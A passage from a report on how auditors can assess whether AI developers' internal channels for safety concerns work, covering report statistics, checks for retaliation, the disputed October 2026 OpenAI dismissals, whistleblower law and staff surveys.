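Medians can also be misleading. At the median NAVEX client, 55% of reports were anonymous, but the estimated share across all reports is only about 28%, based on the published rate for each type of report weighted by how common that type was. Companies that receive many reports evidently get a smaller share of them anonymously. ASIC's 49-day closing time is an average of companies' averages, and the nearest NAVEX equivalent is 42 days, not 28 days.

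NAVEX's report has no benchmarks for the measures that matter most for an escalation path, which are the days taken to acknowledge a concern, the share of concerns escalated and the share answered. An auditor can compare acknowledgment times with legal deadlines or the developer's own promises, such as OpenAI's to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days. For the shares escalated and answered, the best comparison may be the same developer's figures from a year earlier.

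AI developers publish few comparable figures. Microsoft releases some every year, but OpenAI and Anthropic have reporting policies without regular figures. A Future of Life Institute review of developers up to late 2025 lists public disputes and leaks at each company, but no report volumes, substantiation rates or closing times. It found no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, which could mean that staff there have nothing to report or that they are afraid to report concerns.

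### Do more reports mean a healthier company?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from a 2020 journal article on internal reporting systems by two accounting professors, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. NAVEX gave them anonymised records from more than 900 US public companies. They measured how actively each company used its system by the number of reports, the amount of information in each one, and how often managers opened them. They compared this activity with later lawsuits.

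*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the authors' summary of their own study, reports that companies whose use of internal whistleblowing systems was one standard deviation higher had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. The one-year difference in lawsuits is modest, at about one in 25. Companies that used these systems more also had no more reports made about them to outside regulators than other companies did.

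In *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, Welch and Stubben (2020) concluded that "More issues reported is a good thing." By then they had over 2 million reports from more than 1,000 companies, and had found that companies with more reports received fewer government fines.

Companies that received more reports faced fewer lawsuits, so the study rules out the simplest pessimistic view, that they received more reports mainly because they had worse problems. But it cannot show that the reports prevented lawsuits. A well-run company may both encourage people to speak and break fewer rules, so it would face few lawsuits even if nobody used the hotline. Stubben and Welch found that companies that used their reporting systems more were older and more profitable, and that companies whose managers were more insulated from shareholders used theirs less. They could adjust for measurable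 differences, such as size and industry, but not for everything that makes a company well run.

They also could not read the reports, so they could not check whether a report concerned the problem behind a particular lawsuit. Their measure of use included how often managers opened reports, so some of the benefit may be due to attentive managers. An AI developer that gets more reports but ignores them should not expect fewer lawsuits.

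Stubben and Welch (2018) note in *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* that fast-growing companies use their internal reporting systems less. Low report volumes at an AI developer that has doubled its staff may be partly due to new employees not yet knowing where to report.

### A year with no AI safety reports

A developer with 3,000 staff and 1.5 reports per 100 employees, slightly below NAVEX's median, would receive 45 reports a year. If 2% of them concerned AI safety, the expected number of AI safety reports would be 0.9 a year. NAVEX has no category for AI safety, but the nearest one, product quality and safety, had a median share of 1.85% and made up 0.69% of all reports.

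If reports arrive independently at a steady average rate of 0.9 a year, the chance of receiving none in a given year is e⁻⁰·⁹, or 41%. A healthy reporting system can therefore easily have a year without reports, so such a year is not proof that the developer is safe or that staff are afraid to report.

If fear stops nine out of ten safety reports, the expected number falls to 0.09 and the chance of a year with no safety reports rises to 91%, a little over twice the chance at the healthy company. After one such year, an auditor who initially thought fear was as likely as not should put its probability at about 69%. After three in a row it would be 92%, but few auditors can wait that long.

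The result depends heavily on the assumed 2% share. At a company whose main product is AI and whose policy invites safety concerns, the share could easily be 10%. The expected number of safety reports would then be 4.5, and the chance of a year with none would be only 1%. The auditor should use the developer's own share from earlier years, if available, and show how the result changes with the assumed share.

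Better evidence comes from figures with larger expected counts or from outside the channel:

- Reports of every kind from the teams that test and release models. If those teams have 400 people, they should produce about six reports a year about anything, including expenses and bullying. The chance of none is 0.2%, so silence there would be hard to put down to luck.
- Questions. Inquiries made up 8% of reports at NAVEX's clients. Someone who asks whether a problem counts as a concern at least knows that the channel exists.
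- Delay before reporting. The median gap between an incident and the report was eight days at NAVEX's clients, and five for environment, health and safety. A much longer gap in one team may mean that people there hesitate. Even eight days would leave almost no time before a release due in ten.
- Anonymous reporters who come back. At the median client, 31% of anonymous reports had a reporter who returned to the system at least once. If almost nobody returns, they may not trust it, or handlers may never have asked them anything.
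- The response to training. Among ASIC's companies with at least 5,000 staff, those with regular training had a median of 0.45 reports per 100 employees, against 0.05 for those with none. If a developer trains everyone and hears nothing new, ignorance of the channel was probably not the main obstacle.

Searching chats and launch papers for concerns missing from the log is the strongest check. If a developer's log is empty but its launch reviews contain 20 concerns, whether it is handling concerns well depends on how it answered them. If the log is empty and the search also finds nothing, the auditor has to ask staff directly.

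### How targets distort the figures

Stubben and Welch heard from compliance officers that many executive teams had a "goal" of zero reports. Welch explained in Corporate Board Member's *When Lack Of A Red Flag Is A Red Flag* that a company could easily reach that goal by changing the phone number for reports and telling nobody.

A target to increase reports is no better than one to reduce them. A compliance team told to double its reports could do so entirely with complaints unrelated to model safety. NAVEX's clients, for example, have logged complaints about too few snacks in the break room and feral cats in the car park.

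A target for closing times encourages handlers to close cases before the work on them is finished. Depending on the category, NAVEX's clients closed between 15% and 25% of reports within a day, but NAVEX warns that many of these are marked closed in the system while another department is still investigating them. In ASIC's survey, companies that finished investigations in under three weeks confirmed 15% of reports on average, compared with 26% to 33% at slower companies. Only four companies were that fast, so this is only weak evidence that fast investigations can be less thorough.

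Handlers can raise a substantiation rate without improving their investigations. Under NAVEX's formula, the developer with 12 confirmed and 18 rejected cases has a rate of 40%. If handlers relabel six of the rejected cases as having too little information, the rate rises to 50%. An auditor can catch this by rereading a sample of cases in that category and watching for a sudden rise in their number.

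The substantiation rate also varies with who investigates and whether the reporter saw the problem first-hand. In ASIC's survey, companies whose legal team investigated reports substantiated 39% of them on average, compared with 26% where HR investigated. Welch told Corporate Board Member that second-hand reports were 48% more likely to be substantiated than first-hand ones, possibly because people report things they did not see themselves only when the matter is serious. A handler who dismisses second-hand reports may therefore be rejecting some of those most likely to be substantiated.

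For the same reasons, a developer should not tie bonuses to these figures. It can still set deadlines for individual steps, such as a reply from a named person within two days, as long as someone reads a sample of the replies.

### Why "substantiated" suits misconduct better than safety

An investigator can check a report of false expenses against the receipts and determine whether it is true, partly true or false. But many safety concerns are judgements about a risk that nobody has measured yet, and competent people can disagree about them even with all the facts.

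The engineer's concern about the cyberattack test contains both kinds of claim. An investigator can confirm that the software counted 300 unfinished attempts as failures. But if the developer repairs the test and the model succeeds in 15% of attempts, below the 20% threshold, a handler might mark the case "unsubstantiated". The engineer had said only that nobody knew whether the model exceeded the threshold, which was true. Colleagues who saw that label could reasonably conclude that they should stay quiet unless they can first prove the danger, which is the burden that NASA's managers put on the Challenger engineers.

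For safety concerns, the case log should record whether an informed decision-maker answered. Four questions are enough:

1. Did the person who decided have authority to act?
2. Had that person read the reporter's own words and advice from someone able to judge them?
3. Did the decision come before the release or other activity went ahead?
4. Did the reporter receive the decision and the reasons?

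A concern counts as answered only if the answer to all four questions is yes. An executive who reads everything and still releases the model has answered the concern, so developers don't score worse for disagreeing with their staff. The measure also works when nobody knows for years whether the risk was real.

If a developer received eight safety concerns in a year and five met the test, the auditor should report "five of eight" instead of 63%, because one more case would move the percentage by several points. Each of the other three needs its own explanation. Executives could sign a form saying they had read papers they only skimmed, so the auditor should trace a few of the five from first mention to decision. The developer can keep using "substantiated" for the factual part of a concern, such as the counting error, as long as it records the two results separately.

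### Concerns that appear outside the channel

When staff express a worry in public, an auditor can look for the same worry in the log. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results. The count soon passed 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

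Those signatures should not all be counted as reports that failed to reach decision-makers. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing development, arguing that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. No executive at a single developer could have granted that request. The signers also included some of the people at the top of the escalation paths, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, who was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in 2025. Altman said in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI helped shape the wording.

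Differences in signature counts between companies are also hard to interpret. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an early tally, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's employees may be more worried, they may feel safer saying so, or the organisers may have had more friends there.

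The Axios report of 24 November 2026, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), is closer to evidence that concerns are blocked before they reach decision-makers. It relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several employees thought executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become.

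An executive can seem out of touch because nobody passed on the warnings, or because they read every one and judged the danger to be smaller. Only in the first case did the concerns fail to reach the executive. Mills's anonymous sources described active debate inside the companies about whether to release new models or even train them, which suggests that the subject, at least, was no secret. Mills did not say how many sources worked at each company or whether any had used a reporting channel. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work, so someone there with authority had acted on at least one safety problem.

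An auditor can still use the letter and the Axios report to choose subjects to search for, such as automated AI research and models that hide their reasoning. If hundreds of people at a developer signed the letter but the developer's log contains nothing on those subjects, the auditor should find out where staff discussed them and whether anyone with authority to act took part. The auditor should not try to work out who spoke to Axios, because that would frighten the people whose silence is in question.

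The date of a fall in reports can also help explain it. Three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denied that it dismisses people for raising concerns. At NAVEX's median rate, a company with OpenAI's LinkedIn headcount of about 10,500 would receive around 43 reports a quarter. If OpenAI had been receiving that many and the number fell to 25 after the dismissals, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the fall. A fall in internal reports while more staff were talking to journalists would be stronger evidence of fear than either change by itself.

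## Checking whether people who raised concerns were punished

An auditor has to look for retaliation without waiting for complaints. A developer may have no complaints on file because nobody suffered retaliation, or because the people who did were afraid to complain. Someone who lost a promotion after using the reporting channel has little reason to use it again, especially if the same Compliance team would handle the complaint. Others may never be sure whether they were punished. The engineer with the 300 unfinished test attempts could keep the same job and salary but never again be invited to test a model, with no record of why.

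### Following reporters for a year or more

The auditor first lists everyone who raised a concern in a given period. Some names come from the case log, and the search of chats and launch papers adds people who never filed a report. The list should also include anyone a manager wrongly suspected of writing an anonymous report. It should include people who have since left, because a list of current staff would omit everyone the company dismissed.

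For each person who raised a concern, the auditor records when that person's managers learned of it, then tracks the person's pay, review scores, projects, system access and any departure. The tracking lasts at least a year because the first bonus or promotion round may be ten months away. The auditor also compares each person with three or four colleagues who raised no concern but were at the same level and had similar work and reviews beforehand. Poor reviews after the concern was raised do not clearly show punishment if the person's earlier reviews were also poor.

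A manager could use a list of everyone who raised a concern to retaliate against them. The auditor should therefore request HR data for whole teams and privately match it against the list, so that the request doesn't reveal who raised concerns.

### Four dismissals among 20 reporters

Suppose a developer dismissed 4 of 20 reporters within a year, compared with 5% of similar colleagues. At the colleagues' rate, the expected number is one. If each reporter independently had a 5% chance of dismissal, the probability of four or more would be:

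1 − [0.95²⁰ + 20(0.05)(0.95¹⁹) + 190(0.05²)(0.95¹⁸) + 1,140(0.05³)(0.95¹⁷)] ≈ 0.016

Chance alone would therefore produce this result about 1.6% of the time. That is a good reason to open the four files, but it does not mean retaliation is 98.4% likely.

The colleagues may be a poor match because safety researchers often handle more secrets than other engineers, which gives them more opportunities to break information rules. If the normal dismissal rate for safety researchers is 10%, four or more dismissals would occur by chance about 13% of the time. Some people may also raise a concern because they expect to lose their jobs and hope it will protect them.

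The dismissals may not be independent either. If three of the four people lost their jobs on the same day after one investigation, the developer made only two decisions, and two or more such decisions would occur by chance roughly a quarter of the time.

The test is even worse at showing that a developer did not retaliate. If retaliation doubled the reporters' risk of dismissal from 5% to 10%, an auditor who required four dismissals before concluding that there was retaliation would miss it 87% of the time. Changes in pay and projects affect more people than dismissals, so they may reveal a pattern sooner. But an auditor who tests five independent measures at the usual 5% level has about a 23% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference by luck, so the auditor should choose the main measure before seeing the data.

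### Reading the dismissal files

Statistics cannot show why a particular person was dismissed, so the auditor reads each file and arranges its contents by date. When an employee raised a concern in May and was dismissed for poor performance in June, the stated reason is more convincing if a manager recorded the problem in March than if the first record of it is from June. The auditor should also check when the documents were created, since a manager can backdate a memo.

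Equal treatment matters as much as timing. Suppose a reporter was fired for sending a test file to a personal email account. The auditor finds that 11 colleagues also sent work files to personal accounts, and that nine of them got a reminder and two got a written warning. The reporter broke a rule, but the developer still has to explain the harsher penalty. It might do so easily if the reporter's file contained model weights and the colleagues' files contained meeting notes.

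The developer may have no record of those 11 colleagues if it searched only the reporter's email. Most people break some minor rule over a few years, so a company that investigates only its critics will find violations only among them. The auditor should ask what prompted the search and repeat it on a sample of other staff.

### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, as the Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Both researched monitorability, or how well people can follow a model's written reasoning and catch misbehaviour. Wang co-led work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe.

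OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that some of the information related to the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The company had not named the outside organisation that allegedly received the information.

A week later the three gave their own accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), he wrote, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied ever doing. Wang said the stated reason was her access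 to an executive's email.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still developing during the work, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni, who was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, said he had coordinated with directors and executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

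Wang had access to the inbox for recruiting. She said she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT did not. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes. The three also denied being the source of a press article about OpenAI models that were harder to monitor. They had heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but said that OpenAI had never raised it with them.

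OpenAI denied retaliating, saying the dismissals followed an investigation and "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that each of the three researchers had violated policy more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter.

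Those recommendations were to keep the promise of embedded assessors, preserve monitorability, and state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The last is the most relevant to the dispute. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say that conduct the company considered normal in September became grounds for dismissal.

Koch and two co-authors argued that OpenAI's late disclosure of several incidents was a reason not to trust its word. That history affects the company's credibility, but it doesn't show what these three employees did. The researchers' account is more detailed than OpenAI's, which makes it easier to check but not necessarily true. Their letter doesn't identify a particular warning that led to the dismissals, so an auditor would first need to establish what concerns each of them had raised, when and with whom. Support for slowing AI development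 probably doesn't explain the dismissals on its own, since 394 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

Twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models until there was independent oversight, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict outside assessors. OpenAI did not end that work, and in November it named METR as one of its four embedded assessors. It did partly restrict the assessors, giving them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised, but nothing public shows that the dismissals were the reason.

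### Records that would decide between the accounts

| Disputed point | Records | Would support OpenAI | Would support the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak's contact with METR | His messages, METR's copies, and the rules in force on each date | He sent material that a written rule already prohibited | Managers had approved similar messages, or wrote the rule later |
| Balesni's work with other companies | Drafts he shared and notes of his check-ins | He shared details that his managers had told him to remove | His managers knew what he was sharing and accepted it |
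| Wang's access to the inbox | IT tickets, mailbox logs and her message to the executive | She opened sensitive emails repeatedly, or never asked IT to remove her access | She asked IT before the incident, opened one email and reported it at once |
| Why OpenAI investigated | The first request for an investigation and the messages around it | Evidence of a breach prompted it | An objection by one of the three prompted it |
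| Why OpenAI dismissed them | Approval papers and notes of the exit meetings | The reasons are specific and match its later statements | The reasons changed after the dismissals |
| Equal treatment | Discipline records for similar breaches | Others lost their jobs for comparable conduct | Others received a reminder or nothing |

The answers could differ for each of the three, and the records could support both sides at once. For example, Korbak might have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced only against people whose views it disliked. The Safety and Security Committee, which received the letter, could ask someone independent of management to examine the records without publishing any trade secrets.

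### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of OpenAI's Superalignment Team, lost his job in April 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relayed a report that OpenAI had dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner gave a different account, which Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI #8*. He said that after a major security incident he shared with the board a memo he had written, and that HR gave him an official warning for doing so. In the memo, he warned that spies, particularly Chinese ones, could steal model weights and research secrets.

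OpenAI's official reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner was mainly that he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers six months earlier. But Mowshowitz quotes Aschenbrenner as saying OpenAI told him that the security memo was why "this is a firing and not a warning". OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his separation. An auditor could look for notes of the dismissal meeting and for the HR warning, which should exist if Aschenbrenner is right.

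In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The auditor would compare the date of the employee's complaint with the dates of her objections, and check how OpenAI treated other managers who faced similar accusations. The auditor should not assume the complaint was a pretext. If he made it in good faith, he also raised a concern and deserves protection.

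### What the law asks about motive

Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told his supervisor that colleagues on the trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports. He had recently received a strong performance review, but UBS dismissed him soon afterwards and said it was cutting jobs. A jury sided with Murray. An appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove that UBS intended to retaliate.

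In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that whistleblowers suing under Sarbanes-Oxley do not have to prove retaliatory intent. An employee must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the employer's adverse action. The employer can still win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

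An employer can therefore retaliate without ill will toward the employee. If a manager dismisses a researcher who keeps raising problems because the manager sincerely thinks they would be happier elsewhere, the researcher's reports contributed to the dismissal. On Aschenbrenner's account, his memo was the reason he was dismissed rather than warned, so it would have contributed even if he had also leaked something. However, the statute protects only the concerns it covers, and his memo may not have alleged any securities violation.

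A report that merely "tended to affect" the decision does not qualify as a "contributing factor". In 2025 the appeals court overturned Murray's verdict again and ordered a new trial because the jury instructions had included such reports.

California divides the burden of proof the same way for claims under SB 53 and section 1102.5. For section 1102.5 claims, it also presumes retaliation if the punishment comes within 90 days of the protected report, unless the employer gives a legitimate reason. An auditor can use the same 90-day period to decide which files to read first.

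None of this clearly helps someone who gave information to a private evaluator. Before the three researchers gave their accounts, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told his followers that California law protects disclosures inside the company or to government, but not to private third parties. Nolan quotes his view that the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private third parties. Bullock added that a lawful dismissal could still be wrong.

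The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Senator Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment also covers contractors. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, call the act the strongest federal proposal but see three significant gaps in it. The act was still a proposal when they wrote in August. It would protect reports within the company and to government, so it would probably not protect Korbak's messages to METR either.

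### When colleagues fall silent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers how a dismissal affects other staff separately from whether it was justified. Its rules prohibit employers from punishing people who raise safety concerns. It also uses the term "chilling effect" for an event or decision that leads staff to believe the company discourages such concerns. If staff stop raising concerns as a result, the plant has a problem even if they were wrong about the event.

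In 2016, for example, the commission wrote to the Tennessee Valley Authority about a "chilled work environment" among the operators of its Watts Bar plant. It was concerned that operators feared retaliation if they raised safety issues, and it asked the company to explain how it would fix this. Many nuclear companies have a panel review serious disciplinary action in advance for signs of retaliation and its likely effect on colleagues.

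An AI developer could easily adopt such a panel. It should include someone outside the employee's management chain, and a board committee should see any case in which the employee had recently raised a safety concern. A company may be unable to explain a dismissal to everyone for privacy reasons, but it can explain the rule it applied. At OpenAI, that would mean telling staff what they may share with METR, who can approve it, and whether the rule changed in 2026.

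An auditor can look for a chilling effect at OpenAI without first deciding who was right about the dismissals. The auditor can check how often safety staff contacted outside evaluators before and after 1 October, whether they began asking lawyers to approve routine messages, and whether objections disappeared from launch reviews. Some of these changes could simply mean that staff are handling secrets more carefully, though that would be a less convincing explanation for a fall in objections raised only within the company.

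## Using staff surveys as evidence of willingness to speak up

Case logs, chats and dismissal files rarely show when an engineer saw a problem and said nothing. The simplest way to find out how many people have done this is to survey all staff without recording names. But people who are afraid to report a concern may also be afraid to admit their silence in a survey, and those who say they would speak up are only predicting their own behaviour.

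### Psychological safety and the hospital error study

Many surveys about speaking up draw on Amy Edmondson's work on psychological safety. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she defined it as a team's shared belief that its members can safely take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking an awkward question.

Her scale has seven statements, which people rate from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). Four are favourable: members can raise problems and tough issues, it is safe to take a risk, nobody would deliberately undermine a member's efforts, and the team values and uses members' skills. The other three are unfavourable: the team often holds mistakes against people, it sometimes rejects people for being different, and it is hard to ask for help. The surveyor subtracts each of the three unfavourable ratings from 8, then averages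 all seven.

An average can hide disagreement. If half a team scores 7 and the other half scores 1, the mean is 4, the same as if everyone were neutral. The scale also covers only the immediate team. The engineer with the 300 unfinished test attempts might feel safe telling colleagues about them but not telling an executive.

In an earlier study, from 1996, Edmondson compared drug errors in eight hospital nursing units. She expected the better teams to make fewer errors, but units with better-rated leadership and working relationships had higher rates of detected errors. A second researcher, who knew neither the ratings nor the error rates, then visited the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates. Edmondson concluded that the better teams were probably reporting more of their errors, not making more. The sample is small, but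 the study is a good reason not to assume that a team reporting many problems is a bad one.

Later reviews support the link between psychological safety and speaking up. Lance Frazier and colleagues (2017) combined 136 samples and found that people who felt safer shared more information and showed more learning behaviour, such as asking for feedback. But Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan (2021) treated speaking up and staying silent as separate behaviours, and found that psychological safety was more closely related to whether people withheld concerns, while the belief that they could make a difference was more closely related to whether they spoke up. A survey should therefore ask staff both whether they feel safe raising concerns and whether they expect anyone to act on them.

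### Knowledge, willingness and experience

| What the question measures | Sample items for AI research staff | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the channel | "Without looking it up, name someone who can delay a model release." "Where would you send a concern about your own manager?" | People can know a route and never use it |
| Willingness to use it | "If a release paper misreported a test, I would tell someone outside my team before the release." "I expect that someone who could stop the release would read my concern." | The answer is a prediction |
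| Experience of using it | "In the past year, did you see a problem that you thought should delay or change a release or training run?" If yes: "Whom did you tell?" "Did you receive a decision and reasons?" | Few people may have had a concern, and some of those have left |

The survey's knowledge questions have right and wrong answers, which makes them more useful than questions asking staff whether they agree that they "know how to report". If 30 people name an executive who has no power over releases, the developer can correct the mistake with an email.

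Questions about whether staff would speak up are the easiest to answer too favourably. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange (2012) asked students what they would do if a researcher told them to recruit friends for an unethical experiment, and 64.5% said they would report the researcher to an ethics committee. When other students were put in that situation, 9.4% did so. The gap between what people say and what they do may be smaller at an AI developer, because engineers are not students and raising a concern with a manager is easier than reporting a stranger to a committee, but it would be unwise to assume there is none.

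Answers about what staff have experienced are stronger evidence than answers about what they would do, because they describe events that have already happened and an auditor can compare the totals with other records. In a hypothetical survey answered by 240 research staff, 204 (85%) say they would speak up. Sixty say they had a serious concern in the past year. Of those, 42 told someone and 25 received a decision with reasons. So 18 of the 60 (30%) kept quiet, twice the 15% who did not say they would speak up.

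The auditor can then compare the number of people who said they raised a concern, 42, with the case log. If the log has only 12 entries from the same teams, some of the difference may be because several people raised the same problem, so the survey should also ask for the general subject of each concern. People may misremember or avoid admitting that they stayed silent, but the answers of the 18 who said they did are the most direct evidence an auditor is likely to get of concerns that nobody raised.

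### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the term "safety-conscious work environment" for a workplace where employees feel free to raise safety concerns with managers or the commission without fear of retaliation. Its inspectors interview plant staff about this, and its 2005 guidance to the industry describes surveys as one tool to use alongside interviews, observation and trends in reported concerns.

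After severe corrosion was found in the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio in 2002, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the operator to obtain an independent assessment of the plant's safety culture every year for five years. The assessments covered whether staff felt free to raise concerns. Repeating the assessment makes it harder for a company to pass just because it was assessed in a good month.

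Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes (2014) surveyed 2,876 people at 63 US nuclear sites and found that sites with better safety culture scores tended to perform better on several safety measures. The scores were more clearly related to performance in the same year than to later performance, so good performance may have improved people's opinion of the plant, rather than a better safety culture improving performance.

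### England's NHS staff survey

The NHS (2026) received answers from 751,088 staff at its 206 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and other services in England. Four of the questions were about speaking up, and the results for all four were the lowest in five years.

| Share of trust staff who agreed | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice | 75.2% | 71.6% | 71.1% |
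| Confident that the organisation would address such a concern | 59.5% | 56.8% | 55.5% |
| Feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns them | 62.1% | 61.8% | 60.3% |
| Confident that the organisation would address it | 49.8% | 49.5% | 47.6% |

In 2025, the share of healthcare staff who felt safe speaking up was 13 to 16 percentage points higher than the share who expected action. The National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up in healthcare* (2025) calls this the "action gap". At a developer with the same gap, another campaign telling staff that reporting is safe would do little good, because many of them already believe it but doubt that anyone would respond.

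Staff may also lack trust in their employer even when they agree that it encourages reporting. Patient Safety Learning (2026), a charity, points out that 86% of respondents said their organisation encourages them to report errors and near misses, but 41% did not agree that it treats the people involved fairly. That 41% includes people who neither agreed nor disagreed, so it does not mean that two in five had seen unfair treatment.

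None of the four questions in the table is about what people have done, but the NHS does ask whether staff reported violence and harassment. Among staff who had experienced physical violence at work, 75% said that they or a colleague had reported it, compared with 55% for harassment, bullying or abuse. An AI developer could easily ask staff who have had a safety concern whether they or a colleague reported it.

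Veronica Toffolutti and David Stuckler (2019) compared openness scores from the NHS survey with death rates at 137 English acute hospital trusts. A one-point rise in their standardised score was associated with a 6.5% lower death rate. They could not show that openness caused the difference, because a hospital with enough nurses might have both fewer deaths and more staff willing to speak up.

### What surveys of AI staff have found

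There are no good public figures for the share of staff at any leading developer who know and trust its reporting channels. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors and found that "a large share" did not know of or understand their companies' internal systems. It has not published how many interviews it conducted or how it found the participants. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using official channels.

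People who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity are probably more worried than their colleagues. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* reported that every insider AIWI had spoken to supported publishing whistleblowing policies, which would be surprising in a random sample. It also reported an "okay" impression of at least one company's system, so the interviews were not uniformly negative. The interviews are good evidence that some staff distrust the channels, but they cannot show how many do.

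AIWI has since opened a larger survey to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up and how people disclose problems. Coventry University's ethics board approved it. AIWI plans to check that respondents work at these companies partly by controlling where they enter the survey and asking questions that only insiders could answer. AIWI had not published results by early December 2026. The results may be of limited use for auditing any one developer, because employees can leave out their employer's name and AIWI does not intend to compare companies.

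*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted by the industry and 40% said they feared losing equity.

This was a question about experience, but it covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy" together. The 82% would include both workers who let an exaggerated marketing claim pass and workers who ignored a dangerous test result. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than the staff of the leading developers. Before giving the figure any weight, an auditor would need to know how many people Movchan surveyed, where they worked and how it recruited them.

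### The people who do not answer

If 60% of staff answer a survey and 85% of them say they would speak up, the developer knows the answers of only 51% of its staff who would (0.60 × 0.85). The other 40% of staff did not respond. If none of them would speak up, the true share is 51%. If all of them would, it is 91%. With *r* as the response rate and *p* as the share of respondents who say yes:

lowest possible share = *rp*

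highest possible share = *rp* + (1 − *r*)

The gap between the lowest and highest possible shares is always 1 − *r*, where *r* is the response rate, so a larger workforce does not narrow it. The NHS received over 750,000 answers from trust staff, which leaves almost no random sampling error. But its response rate was 49%, so the share of all trust staff who would feel secure raising a clinical concern could be anywhere from 35% to 86%.

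Some people ignore surveys because they are busy or on holiday, so the extremes are unlikely. If the non-respondents at the developer were half as likely to speak up as the respondents, the true share would be 68%. An auditor should report the full range first and then explain any assumption that narrows it.

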